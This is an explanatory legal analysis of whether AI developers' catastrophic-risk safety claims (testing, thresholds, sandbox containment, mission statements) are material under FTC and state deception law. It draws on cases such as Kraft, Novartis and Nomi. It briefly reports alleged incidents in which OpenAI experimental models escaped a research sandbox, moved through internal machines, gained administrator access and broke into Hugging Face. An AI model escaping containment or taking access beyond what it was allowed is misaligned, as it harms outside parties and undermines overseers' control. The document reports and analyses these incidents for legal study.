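# Whether catastrophic-risk safety claims are material to buyers of AI products

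## What materiality means and which safety claims are at issue

Under United States consumer protection law, a misleading claim is unlawful deception only if it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect a buyer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it. The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish many catastrophic-risk safety claims, which are statements about how they keep those systems from causing mass harm, for instance through large cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. It is disputed whether these claims are material to the people and firms that buy AI products. If they are not, deception law cannot reach a company that makes them falsely.

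### The law of deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce." The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency responsible for consumer protection and competition, enforces the section; private buyers cannot sue under it. Section 5 contains no definition of "deceptive". The FTC (1983) supplied one in a letter to the chairman of a House committee, now known as the Deception Statement, which condenses earlier cases into three elements:

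1. There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. A representation can be an express claim, stated outright in words, or an implied claim, which reasonable buyers take from a message though the seller never states it.
2. The FTC judges the message from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the seller addresses a particular group, such as doctors, the standard is a reasonable member of that group.
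3. The representation, omission or practice must be material.

The reasonable-consumer element protects companies from outlandish readings of their claims, such as the FTC's example of a buyer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. It also excludes puffery, which is vague or exaggerated praise that reasonable buyers do not take as fact. To satisfy this element, a claim need only mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers, not a majority.

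The Deception Statement is still the test in use. A federal appeals court cited it with approval in the 1992 case Kraft v. FTC, according to the advertisers' association ANA (2025). In July 2026 the FTC proposed applying it to companies that market AI systems as accurate while steering their output toward other aims without disclosing it, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026). The proposal concerns ideological slant, not catastrophic risk, but it confirms that the ordinary rules on deception cover what AI companies say about their own products.

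Every state also has a statute against deceptive practices, and many of these statutes cover unfair practices too, according to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), a paper on AI products that do not work. These statutes, often called UDAP laws, make up state deception law. Attorneys general enforce them, and in many states private plaintiffs can also sue, though tests for materiality differ by state. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under his state's statute, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026).

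### Materiality, falsity, reliance and injury

The FTC defines a material misrepresentation as one "likely to affect a consumer's choice of or conduct regarding a product". The word "conduct" means the test also covers what consumers do with a product after buying it. One of the agency's examples is a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for installing oil filters.

The FTC also takes consumer preferences as given and does not ask whether they are objectively justified. It cites a standard legal treatise, the Restatement of Torts, for the point that a fact can be material without affecting a transaction's finances, because ordinary people also regard "more-or-less sentimental considerations" as important. The same rule can defeat a claim of deception, because a real difference between two products is immaterial if it would not change what people choose. The FTC presumes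 that some kinds of claim are material. For the rest, it may ask for evidence such as a survey or a price difference.

A false statement is not necessarily material. If a company announces that it tested a model for six weeks when the work took five, hardly any buyer would care. The International Center for Law & Economics (2017), a research group wary of expansive consumer regulation, criticized the FTC's case against Nomi, a company that tracked shoppers' phones in stores. The group argued that the agency treated a misstatement as deceptive without establishing that it was material to consumers. It later argued in its *ICLE Comments to the FTC on AI Suppression* that enforcement against AI companies needs concrete misrepresentations about material attributes of their products.

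The FTC does not have to prove reliance, which means that a particular person believed the claim and acted on it. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) wrote in comments to the agency that the FTC must show a material misrepresentation likely to mislead reasonable consumers, but need not show that the statement in fact deceived a particular one. So the agency could bring a case over an AI safety policy without producing a customer who had read the policy and subscribed because of it.

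Injury is the most confusing of these terms, because in the Deception Statement the FTC calls injury and materiality "different names for the same concept". In this sense, buyers are injured when deception leads them to make a choice they would not otherwise have made. ANA notes that the agency need not prove any actual injury beyond that. A customer can therefore be injured even if the product does everything she bought it to do, and much of the argument over AI safety claims depends on this possibility.

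### Frontier AI, catastrophic risk and safety frameworks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Buyers get these models as chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as a service that other software calls on, and increasingly as agents, which carry out long tasks using a customer's files, accounts and tools. Before selling a model, its developer trains it, tests it and often uses it internally. A dangerous capability can therefore cause harm when a customer uses the model, or inside the company before the model goes on sale.

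Catastrophic risk has no single definition. Anthropic uses the term in a note to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for the gravest harms that advanced AI might do, such as threatening humanity's existence or destabilizing global systems. It distinguishes this plain meaning from the specific thresholds in laws such as California's SB 53. One of Anthropic's own thresholds concerns weapons that could cause events as bad as COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI's governance framework (2026) covers cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. KQED described a smaller example of loss of control from July 2026, in which OpenAI models under test exploited an unknown software flaw and moved between machines inside the company's research network until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that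 hosts AI models and data.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what safeguards it then applies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. OpenAI followed that December, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites frameworks from Amazon, the Korean company NAVER and the Emirati company G42. The safeguards a framework requires usually depend on a model's capabilities. OpenAI's framework, for example, has two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI also requires safeguards during its development. An internal group reviews the safeguards and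 makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decisions.

Companies can also rewrite these policies on their own, a weakness that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) links to competitive pressure. Anthropic made a large change to its policy in February 2026. The earlier version committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The current version separates the company's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI thought it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. Under deception law, a claim about a framework has to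 be judged against the version in force when the company made the claim, and a more candid policy contains fewer commitments that the company could break.

### Four sample claims

Catastrophic-risk safety claims range from technical reports to statements of purpose. Four sample claims, all in current company documents, cover most of that range.

(a) The testing claim is that the company tested a model for a named danger before release. OpenAI described "Our latest internal evaluations of Astra, one of our upcoming models" in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, posted in the security section of its website on August 7, 2026. OpenAI reported that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. By September 1, further tests had led OpenAI to conclude that the model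 met that threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*.

(b) The threshold claim is that the company will not train or release a model past a certain level of danger without safeguards. OpenAI writes in its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until their risks are "sufficiently minimized". Anthropic's commitment is more hedged. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, but does not guarantee that they will defeat every attacker. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive made a related statement on November 30, 2026, writing that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that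 safety and security measures could keep up.

(c) The containment claim is that the company isolates and monitors its internal experiments. A heading in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a safety post of November 18, 2026, reads "During research: contain models in sandboxed environments". A sandbox is a computing environment cut off from other systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an earlier post on the company's website, describes automated monitors that examine a model's internal activity and actions and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The company also concedes there that its earlier monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

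(d) The mission claim is that safety is core to the company's purpose. In the same August post, OpenAI wrote, "Alignment research is central to our mission." Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as intended. The description attached to the *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page on Anthropic's website calls the company "an AI safety and research company".

The wording of some of these claims makes them easier for a court to assess than others. The testing and containment claims report facts that an investigator could check against a company's records. The threshold claim is a promise about future conduct, and applying the word "sufficiently" takes considerable judgment. The mission claim is the closest to puffery, but not every grand phrase is protected as puffery. The FTC once rejected that defense for a television antenna sold as an "electronic miracle" because the phrase made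 the seller's other exaggerations more believable.

Most of this wording also consists of process claims, which describe how a company makes a product rather than how the product performs for the buyer. OpenAI published the wording in policy documents and company posts that regulators and researchers read, not in conventional advertisements. However, the web pages for *Path to Astra* and *Managing frontier AI risk* carry a "Try ChatGPT" link at the top, and *Path to Astra* has a section on what the model's safeguards will mean for users.

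### A harm that falls on everyone

The main difficulty in calling such claims material is that a buyer's exposure to the feared harm does not depend on which product she buys. Take an accountant who pays for ChatGPT to draft letters to clients. If OpenAI's containment claim is false and an experimental model escapes, the victim may be Hugging Face, a hospital, or someone she has never heard of, while her letters are as good as before. She would have been just as exposed to the escaped model had she subscribed to Claude instead, and her one subscription does not noticeably change how OpenAI runs its laboratory. She could greatly fear an AI catastrophe and still have no selfish reason to let the claim guide her choice.

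Statements from both sides of the regulatory fight can be used to support this argument. Anthropic justifies its revised policy by citing a "collective action problem", in which the overall risk depends on many developers, so caution by one may not make the world safer. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, warns in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that a future loss of control could endanger "any product or service that relies on a computer system or internet connection". A danger that broad should be taken seriously, but it gives a customer little reason to prefer one seller to another. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A buyer who believes this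 may see no safer supplier to switch to.

Safeguards can make a product less appealing to some buyers. Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse include classifiers that block dangerous requests, with exemptions for trusted users. A biologist whose legitimate question is blocked might prefer a less strict competitor.

All of this, however, is a prediction about what buyers want, and the law does not require their reasons to be selfish. If a good number of customers would leave a supplier that ran dangerous experiments carelessly, a false claim of care is likely to affect their choice. It doesn't matter that the product works, because the FTC takes buyers' preferences as given. People avoid clothing brands that treat workers badly, for example, even though doing so doesn't get them a better shirt. Whether AI buyers feel the same way about catastrophic risk is a question of fact.

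Buyers also have a selfish reason to care, and it is stronger for agents than for chatbots, because an agent that acts outside its instructions can damage the person who deployed it. OpenAI expects misaligned behaviors such as deception and unauthorized access to create increasingly serious risk. The California Attorney General alleges that swarms of OpenAI's experimental agents compromised the company's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. A firm deciding whether to give an agent its passwords and source code could reasonably want to know how well the developer controls its models. Since materiality covers conduct as well as purchase, a false assurance would be material if it led the firm to grant more access than it otherwise would.

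According to the same complaint, OpenAI puts safeguards into its released models that it omits or removes during experiments, so an escape in testing is weaker evidence about the version a customer buys. It is still some evidence about the company's monitoring, particularly if, as the attorney general recounts, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack. Buyers have little selfish reason to care about safeguards against biological weapons, because weak safeguards put a customer whose own use is harmless in no more danger than a neighbor who has never used AI. A case for materiality there has to rest on what the customer cares about beyond her own purchase.

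## When the FTC presumes that a claim is material

Whether enough AI buyers care about catastrophic risk is a question of fact, but the FTC does not always need evidence to answer it. The agency presumes that several kinds of claim are material, and the company then has to offer evidence that its claim would not have affected buyers. These presumptions could decide an early case about AI safety claims, because neither side is likely to have good data on what subscribers would have done if they had known the truth.

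### The presumptions

The FTC's broadest presumption, set out in the Deception Statement, is that all express claims are material. The FTC takes its reasoning from a 1980 Supreme Court decision on advertising by electric utilities. A business that promotes its product in certain words probably believes that buyers are interested in them. The Court drew this inference only in "the absence of factors that would distort the decision to advertise". If a company makes a statement for some other reason, such as a legal duty to publish it, the statement is much weaker evidence of what its customers want.

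This condition weakens the presumption for statements a company makes under political pressure, for instance at a congressional hearing. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a filing from a technology policy think tank, concludes that the FTC could not base a deception case on such statements. That goes too far, because the FTC could still prove materiality with evidence. The weaker presumption matters for safety frameworks because California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish them.

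The presumption is narrower for implied claims. The FTC infers that an implied claim is material when it has evidence that the seller intended to make it, because a seller is unlikely to imply something it thinks buyers will ignore. For example, American Home Products tried to distinguish its painkiller Anacin from aspirin, although Anacin's painkilling ingredient was aspirin. The FTC took this effort as a strong sign that buyers would care about the true ingredients. When there is no evidence of intent for an implied claim and no other presumption applies, the agency promises "special caution to ensure materiality exists".

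The FTC presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary buyer would need the missing information to evaluate the product. It also presumes that a claim is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that the claim was false. For example, if an AI developer's engineers knew that its monitoring had failed while the company still promised that monitoring on its website, the FTC could presume materiality even for an implied claim.

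An omission is deceptive, however, only if it leaves buyers with a false impression. It isn't enough that they would have liked to know more. The FTC once dismissed a complaint about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. It might want similar evidence before accepting that ChatGPT subscribers assume anything about the security of OpenAI's research network.

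The last presumption depends on a claim's subject. The FTC considers claims material if they significantly involve health, safety or other matters that would concern a reasonable consumer. Depending on the facts, it also presumes that information about a product's central characteristics is material, and it cites cases on purpose, safety, efficacy and cost. In one case, a manufacturer advertised that only its air conditioners assured cooling on extra hot, humid days. In another, a correspondence school did not make clear how many lessons its students would have to submit, and therefore pay for. The FTC uses slightly weaker language for other subjects. It calls information about durability, performance, warranties and quality "likely to be material" and says another agency's findings on a product may be material.

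### Proof and rebuttal in Kraft and Novartis

Where no presumption applies, the FTC may need evidence that buyers would consider the claim important. Its examples are a higher price for the product with the advertised feature, a reliable consumer survey, and credible testimony. Where a presumption does apply, the agency says it will always consider "relevant and competent evidence" against it. Two federal appeals court decisions give an idea of how much such evidence a company has to produce.

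In the mid-1980s, Kraft advertised its processed cheese slices, Kraft Singles, by telling parents that each slice contained five ounces of milk. Kraft did use that much milk to make a slice, but processing removed about 30 percent of the milk's calcium. The FTC found that the campaign falsely implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk and that it had more calcium than most imitation slices. In *Kraft v. FTC* (1992), the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld both findings.

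The FTC relied on evidence rather than a presumption to find that the comparison with milk was material. In Kraft's own surveys, 71 percent of respondents rated calcium content extremely or very important in their decision to buy Singles. Forty percent of all respondents, and 52 percent of the women, had significant concerns about getting enough calcium themselves. The agency also considered Kraft's conduct. After a television network, the company's advertising agency and a consumer group raised doubts about the advertisements, an executive recommended keeping the wording because it was largely responsible for the first growth in Singles sales in four years. The court agreed that Kraft evidently thought the claim increased sales.

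The FTC presumed that the comparison with imitation slices was material because it found that Kraft had intended to convey it. It added that sales of Singles had risen even though they cost about 40 percent more than the imitations. The FTC found the consumer surveys Kraft offered in rebuttal inadequate, partly because they gave respondents too few answers to choose from, and the court also accepted that finding.

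The figures in Kraft are less direct evidence of materiality than they seem. Someone who calls calcium very important has not said that she would buy less cheese if she learned that a slice has 30 percent less calcium than she thought. The court did not require evidence that buyers would do so. By the same standard, a survey in which most subscribers called a developer's safety practices very important would be useful evidence, even if it did not measure how many would switch.

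*Novartis Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission*, a 2000 decision of the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, concerned Doan's, a back pain remedy. Ciba-Geigy, a predecessor of Novartis, bought the brand in 1987 and learned from a marketing study that Doan's had "a weak image in comparison to the leading brands". It then spent about $65 million over eight years on advertisements claiming that Doan's treated back pain and contained an ingredient that other over-the-counter painkillers lacked. Both claims were literally true, but together they implied that Doan's worked better than its rivals, and Novartis had no proof that it did.

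In court, Novartis did not dispute that the advertisements made this implied claim or that the claim was likely to deceive. Its only challenge on deception was to materiality. The FTC had presumed the claim was material because Novartis intended it and because it concerned health and the product's efficacy. But Novartis had produced enough contrary evidence that the agency thought it "necessary to look beyond a simple presumption of materiality". The agency considered evidence from experts on both sides and from consumer and marketplace studies, and concluded that efficacy is pivotal when people choose a painkiller. The court found this evidence sufficient.

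Novartis argued most vigorously that Doan's had gained little or no market share during the campaign, so the claim could not have mattered. The court replied that an unsuccessful advertising campaign does not make a claim immaterial. Its explanation conflates materiality with the tendency to mislead, which the FTC treats as separate elements. Still, the result fits a test based on a claim's likely effect rather than its actual effect. An AI company would therefore need more than flat subscription numbers to show that a safety claim was immaterial.

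The best-known survey figures in Novartis are evidence that a belief about Doan's outlasted the advertising campaign, not that it affected what anyone bought. Six months after the advertisements stopped, 77 percent of Doan's users, and 45 percent of people who knew the brand but did not use it, believed it was better than other brands for back pain. The FTC used these figures to justify ordering Novartis to correct the false impression in future advertisements.

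Buyers want calcium in cheese and relief from back pain for themselves or their families, so neither case required a court to decide whether shoppers would consider a danger to strangers. Both companies also made their claims to a mass audience, whereas AI developers usually publish safety frameworks as long documents on their websites. The closest precedent for that kind of promise is a settlement over a privacy policy.

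### Nomi and promises that few people read

Nomi Technologies sold a service that let stores track shoppers by picking up signals from their phones. It collected data on about nine million devices in the first nine months of 2013. Nomi pledged in its privacy policy that people could always opt out on its website and at any store that used the technology. The website option worked, but no store offered a way to opt out. In April 2015 the FTC alleged that the promise of an in-store option was deceptive, and that the policy also falsely implied that stores would tell shoppers about the tracking. Nomi settled without paying a fine and agreed not to misrepresent consumers' choices. The commissioners voted three to two to accept the settlement.

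The three commissioners in the majority treated the case as simple because Nomi had made a false express promise and the FTC presumes that express promises are material. They did not require evidence that anyone had gone to a store expecting to opt out.

Joshua Wright, an economist, argued in dissent that the evidence rebutted the presumption. Nomi's website had 3,840 unique visitors during the period, and 146 of them, or 3.8 percent, opted out there. Wright considered this a high rate compared with similar choices elsewhere online, and inferred that people who cared about tracking had opted out at the first opportunity. He saw little sense in presuming that they would skip an easy option on the website and wait to opt out in a store. The majority answered that the figure was not reliable evidence against materiality, because nobody knew why the other visitors had not opted out. Some might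 have planned to do so in a store, as Nomi had promised they could.

Maureen Ohlhausen, the other dissenter, objected mainly to the FTC bringing the case at all. Nomi had no legal duty to offer an opt-out, so in her view the FTC was punishing a company for doing more than the law required, which would lead other companies to promise less. AI companies could make the same argument about voluntary safety commitments. The argument has some force as policy, but it concerns when the agency should use its power, not whether the promise was material.

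On the opt-out figures, the majority's argument is slightly stronger than Wright's. His 3.8 percent figure shows that some readers of the policy cared about tracking, which if anything supports the view that a promise about opting out was material. It is weaker evidence on whether an in-store option mattered to readers who could already opt out online. The majority had no evidence on that question either and relied on the presumption. The International Center for Law & Economics objected to this lack of evidence in its 2017 criticism of the case.

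The reason for the presumption strengthens this criticism, because the Supreme Court was describing businesses that decide to advertise. A company may write a privacy policy because a law requires one, or because its customers' lawyers ask to see it, so a promise there is weaker evidence of what consumers want. Few consumers see the policy anyway. Nomi's site had fewer than one visitor for every 2,000 phones the company tracked. Low readership would not necessarily defeat an FTC case, though, because materiality depends on how a claim is likely to affect people who encounter it. Slow sales did not save Novartis for much the same reason.

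The FTC has since taken a similar position with AI companies. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports that the agency told firms selling access to their models that it may take action if they break privacy promises, including those in their terms of service. A safety framework is no more obscure than terms of service, and developers give new versions some publicity.

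Nomi gives such a case limited support. No court reviewed the settlement, so it shows only how one FTC majority applied the presumption and binds nobody else. The promise could also affect a specific decision, since a shopper who believed it might wait to opt out until she reached a store, while the company kept collecting her data. A subscriber who believes that OpenAI isolates its experimental models has no comparable decision to make, unless the claim affects which product she chooses or how far she trusts an agent with her files.

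### The sample claims

The testing, threshold and containment claims all contain express statements, so an FTC lawyer would begin by presuming that they are material. The presumption covers only what the company stated outright. But a safety claim's literal words may well be true, as they were in the Kraft and Doan's advertisements, while the message buyers take from them is false.

OpenAI's heading about containing models in sandboxes during research would still be true if a model escaped, as long as OpenAI does run its experiments in sandboxes. But the escape would contradict an implied claim that the sandboxes prevent escapes. To presume that this implied claim is material, the FTC would need evidence that OpenAI intended it or knew it was false, or would have to treat it as a safety claim. OpenAI's description of monitors that should raise an alert within 30 minutes would be easier for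 the FTC to challenge, because it is specific and the company's records would show how the monitors performed.

Similarly, a statement that the company tested a model for cyber capabilities before release is an express claim, and it is false if no test took place. If the company ran a feeble test, the express claim is true, but the implied claim that the test was good enough to be informative is false. The FTC also takes the view that advertisements making objective claims imply that the company has grounds for them. A developer that announced reassuring results from a test it knew to be unsound would lack those grounds.

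The threshold claim is a promise, and the FTC lists failure to perform promised services as an example of deception. OpenAI's promise depends on its own judgment that risks are "sufficiently minimized", which the company could defend as an opinion. But opinions are actionable if the speaker does not honestly hold them or misrepresents the basis for them. The agency also generally treats expert opinions as representations of fact, because people tend to rely on them. Few customers could check whether a model's safeguards against biological weapons are adequate, so OpenAI's assurance is closer to an expert opinion than to sales talk.

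For all three claims, the company would probably reply that it was addressing regulators or researchers and not trying to sell anything. If that is true, the reason for presuming that express claims are material largely no longer applies. The FTC would have to use evidence about the companies' marketing to decide, claim by claim, how far the documents were aimed at buyers.

### Whether "safety" includes the safety of strangers

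The FTC might avoid asking why a company made a claim by relying on the claim's subject instead. The FTC's wording on safety can be read broadly or narrowly. It lists "health, safety, or other areas" that would worry a reasonable consumer, and does not limit safety to the buyer's own. But a few lines later it refers to the safety "of the product or service", which suggests a danger that comes from the product or service itself.

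Even the narrow reading covers some danger to strangers. The only case the FTC cites for the materiality of safety claims concerned Firestone's tires. A tire that fails on a highway can kill people in another car, and the FTC did not separate that danger from the danger to the driver. Because the driver was also at risk, the case gives no direct guidance on a product that works perfectly for its owner and endangers only other people.

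Catastrophic-risk safety claims fall on both sides of this line. A claim about tests for dangerous cyber capabilities is a product safety claim in the ordinary sense, because it concerns a model that the company is about to sell, and an agent that breaks into systems without permission might well harm its user. Claims about safeguards against biological weapons also concern a product on sale, but the danger is almost entirely to people other than the user. The containment claim is the hardest to place, because it often concerns experimental models that nobody can buy.

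For containment, the FTC would probably have to argue that laboratory accidents are among the "other areas" that concern a reasonable consumer. That argument nearly assumes its conclusion, since the dispute is about whether consumers are concerned. In Novartis, the agency was able to appeal to common sense because everyone understands why a person with a bad back wants a pill that works. Even there, it also examined the evidence. Common sense is a worse guide to how much people will inconvenience themselves over a remote danger they share with everyone else. The presumption for express claims is therefore a sounder basis for a containment case, despite its weaknesses.

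### Puffery and the mission claim

The mission claim might be puffery, which does not mislead reasonable buyers, so the question of materiality would never arise. To identify puffery, courts ask whether a statement is specific and measurable enough to prove false. In *Prager University v. Google*, a 2020 case that Szóka and colleagues cite, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that YouTube's statements about giving everyone a voice were puffery. The case arose under the federal false advertising statute, not Section 5, but the FTC uses a similar idea. In 2004 its chairman declined to act on a petition against the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced", saying there was no way to evaluate the petition without evaluating the content of the news.

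"Alignment research is central to our mission" would probably fail on its own for the same reason. There is no accepted measure of how central something is to a mission. Anthropic's description of itself as "an AI safety and research company" has a little more factual content, but it would be false only if the company did hardly any safety research.

Puffery is a less reliable defense when a grand phrase appears beside specific claims, because the FTC judges "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", as one court put it. A statement about the company's mission, placed above a list of tests and safeguards, may make readers more likely to believe the list, much as "electronic miracle" did for the television antenna. The statement may also imply a fact. If a company called alignment central after closing its alignment team, readers could fairly complain that they took the phrase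 to mean such a team existed. A puffery defense would therefore probably defeat a case based only on the mission claim, but the FTC could still use the claim as evidence of the overall impression the company gave.

### The 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

The FTC relied heavily on the presumption of materiality in its July 2026 proposal about companies that secretly steer their AI systems away from accuracy and toward ideological aims. A December 2025 executive order had directed it to produce a policy statement about state laws that require companies to alter "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to publish a draft and invited comments until July 31.

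The FTC can call such steering deceptive only if the steering would make a representation false. In the draft, the FTC finds that representation in the industry's marketing as a whole. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC reasons that by selling AI systems as tools for solving problems, companies have "explicitly and implicitly" represented that the systems produce the best output reasonably achievable. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the supporting examples include Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".

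Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the draft treats these representations as material because consumers rely on them to judge which system suits their purposes. For evidence about consumers, the draft relies mainly on a Forbes column about Anthropic's research, which reports that people accept AI output without further fact-checking more than 90 percent of the time. Szóka and colleagues point out that people may skip the checking because they are busy or lazy. The figure does not measure what people believe about a model's training or whether that belief would change their choice of product.

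Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to January 2021, made the most careful objection on materiality. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026), he notes that the agency promised special caution over implied claims that carry no presumption. In his view, the draft instead presumes that an implied claim is material "across an entire industry". He accepts that the FTC might be able to prove materiality, since people may care whether a system is answering their question or serving a hidden agenda. But he wants the agency to prove it in individual cases, especially where the alleged distortion affects only some answers on contested topics. He also cites Kraft for the rule that the FTC may find an implied claim in an advertisement without outside evidence only if the claim is reasonably clear on its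 face.

The FTC could answer that accuracy is material because it is arguably a central characteristic of a product people buy to answer questions, as cooling is of an air conditioner. Sayyed agrees that claims about performance and efficacy are properly presumed material. The draft is weaker on whether companies made the claim at all. Phrases such as "truth-seeking" are close to puffery, and a collection of slogans from several firms is poor evidence of what any one firm told its customers.

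Sayyed also notes that the FTC examines a case closely before acting if a product is cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because a seller that deceives its customers will lose their repeat business. He thinks many AI services fit this description, and Szóka and colleagues likewise argue that consumers can compare the answers of rival systems for themselves. Neither point helps a company that misdescribes its containment measures, because customers cannot inspect its research network or learn about it by using its chatbot.

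Most of the other comments dealt with speech, discrimination and the meaning of accuracy. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations urged the FTC to withdraw the draft. The National Consumer Law Center asked the FTC to abandon the proposal and argued in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that the agency was wrong to treat the removal of bias as a loss of accuracy. The privacy group EPIC (2026) defended state AI laws as a response to companies that had "failed to live up to their own commitments". FDD, a national security think tank, was more sympathetic to the FTC's premise and described the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026).

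For safety claims, the draft's choice of sources may be its most useful part. The representations it quotes include lines from an OpenAI post on why language models make things up and from Anthropic's research on how people seek personal guidance from Claude. If the FTC regards such posts as statements to consumers, a company would struggle to argue that a post about safety testing is outside deception law simply because it is not an advertisement. The draft gives much less support for the view that a post about safety testing is material, because accuracy affects every answer a subscriber receives, while containment may not affect any.

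At the end of August 2026, a month after comments closed, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. Even a final policy statement would not bind the courts. Sayyed notes that since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges interpret Section 5 without deferring to the agency's policy views.

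## How state laws test materiality

Some state judges, unlike federal ones, must still give weight to the FTC's views on deception. Florida's legislature, for example, directs its courts to give "due consideration and great weight" to the FTC's interpretations of Section 5. The agency's presumptions of materiality could therefore count for more in a Florida court than in a federal one. Other legislatures gave no such instruction, and their courts have developed their own tests. These differences already matter to AI companies because the attorneys general of California, Florida and Arizona have sued OpenAI.

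### California

California has two main statutes on deception. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "fraudulent" business practices, even if the company did not know its statement was false. The False Advertising Law prohibits untrue or misleading statements that a business makes to induce the public to enter into a transaction. Under both, a plaintiff must show that members of the public are likely to be deceived.

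California's definition of materiality appears in the state Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *In re Tobacco II Cases*. Smokers alleged that tobacco companies had misled the public for decades about nicotine and disease. The court held that a private plaintiff who leads such a case must have relied on the deception, but it made reliance fairly easy to prove. If the misrepresentation was material, "a presumption, or at least an inference, of reliance" arises, which the company can try to rebut. A misrepresentation is material if a reasonable person "would attach importance to its existence or nonexistence" when deciding what to do in the transaction. The court later applied this definition to locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." in *Kwikset*.

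The misrepresentation need only have been a substantial factor in the plaintiff's decision, not the decisive one. A plaintiff exposed to a long advertising campaign also doesn't have to identify the particular advertisements that persuaded her. The court drew this rule from cases about cigarette advertising so heavy that one judge called it "saturation advertising". An AI subscriber might try to use the rule by pointing to years of company posts about safety, but a few policy documents on a developer's website are far less extensive than those cigarette campaigns.

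On its face, California's definition is easier to satisfy than the FTC's, because a buyer may attach importance to a developer's tests for biological weapons and still subscribe to whichever model writes the best code. General worry about AI would not be enough, though, since the importance must relate to her decision in the transaction.

Materiality is normally a question of fact in California, unless the misstated fact is so obviously unimportant that no jury could find it material. Although this test refers to a jury, the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that judges try claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and False Advertising Law, even when the government seeks penalties.

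A public prosecutor may not have to prove materiality. California's attorney general sued Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon for hiding the risks of surgical mesh implants, which included chronic pain. Ethicon argued on appeal that the trial judge had ignored materiality. In *California v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the California Court of Appeal confirmed that the state does not need individualized proof of deception, reliance or injury. The court found no earlier decision on whether a public prosecutor seeking civil penalties must prove materiality, and it left the question open. It held that the trial judge's findings would satisfy any such requirement because the hidden risks had affected doctors' treatment decisions. The US Supreme Court later declined to hear the case, which left $302 million in penalties in place, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's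 *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*.

A suit over a catastrophic-risk safety claim would test that open question better than the Ethicon case did, because permanent pain clearly matters to patients. California's attorney general could argue that a false claim about containment is unlawful if it is likely to deceive the public, even if it would not change what anyone buys. The company would reply that materiality is implicit in the idea of deceiving a consumer. A great deal of money could depend on the answer, because penalties run up to $2,500 for each violation of each statute. In Ethicon, the trial judge counted 29,011 violations of the Unfair Competition Law from visits to the company's mesh web pages alone.

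### Massachusetts and New York

Massachusetts courts build materiality into the definition of deception. The leading case is *Aspinall v. Philip Morris Companies, Inc.* (2004), which the state's Supreme Judicial Court decided under chapter 93A, the consumer protection statute. Buyers of Marlboro Lights alleged that Philip Morris had designed the cigarettes to register low tar and nicotine on a smoking machine while giving most smokers at least as much of both as regular cigarettes. The court voted four to three to let them sue as a class. It held that an advertisement is deceptive if it could mislead reasonable consumers "to act differently from the way they otherwise would have acted".

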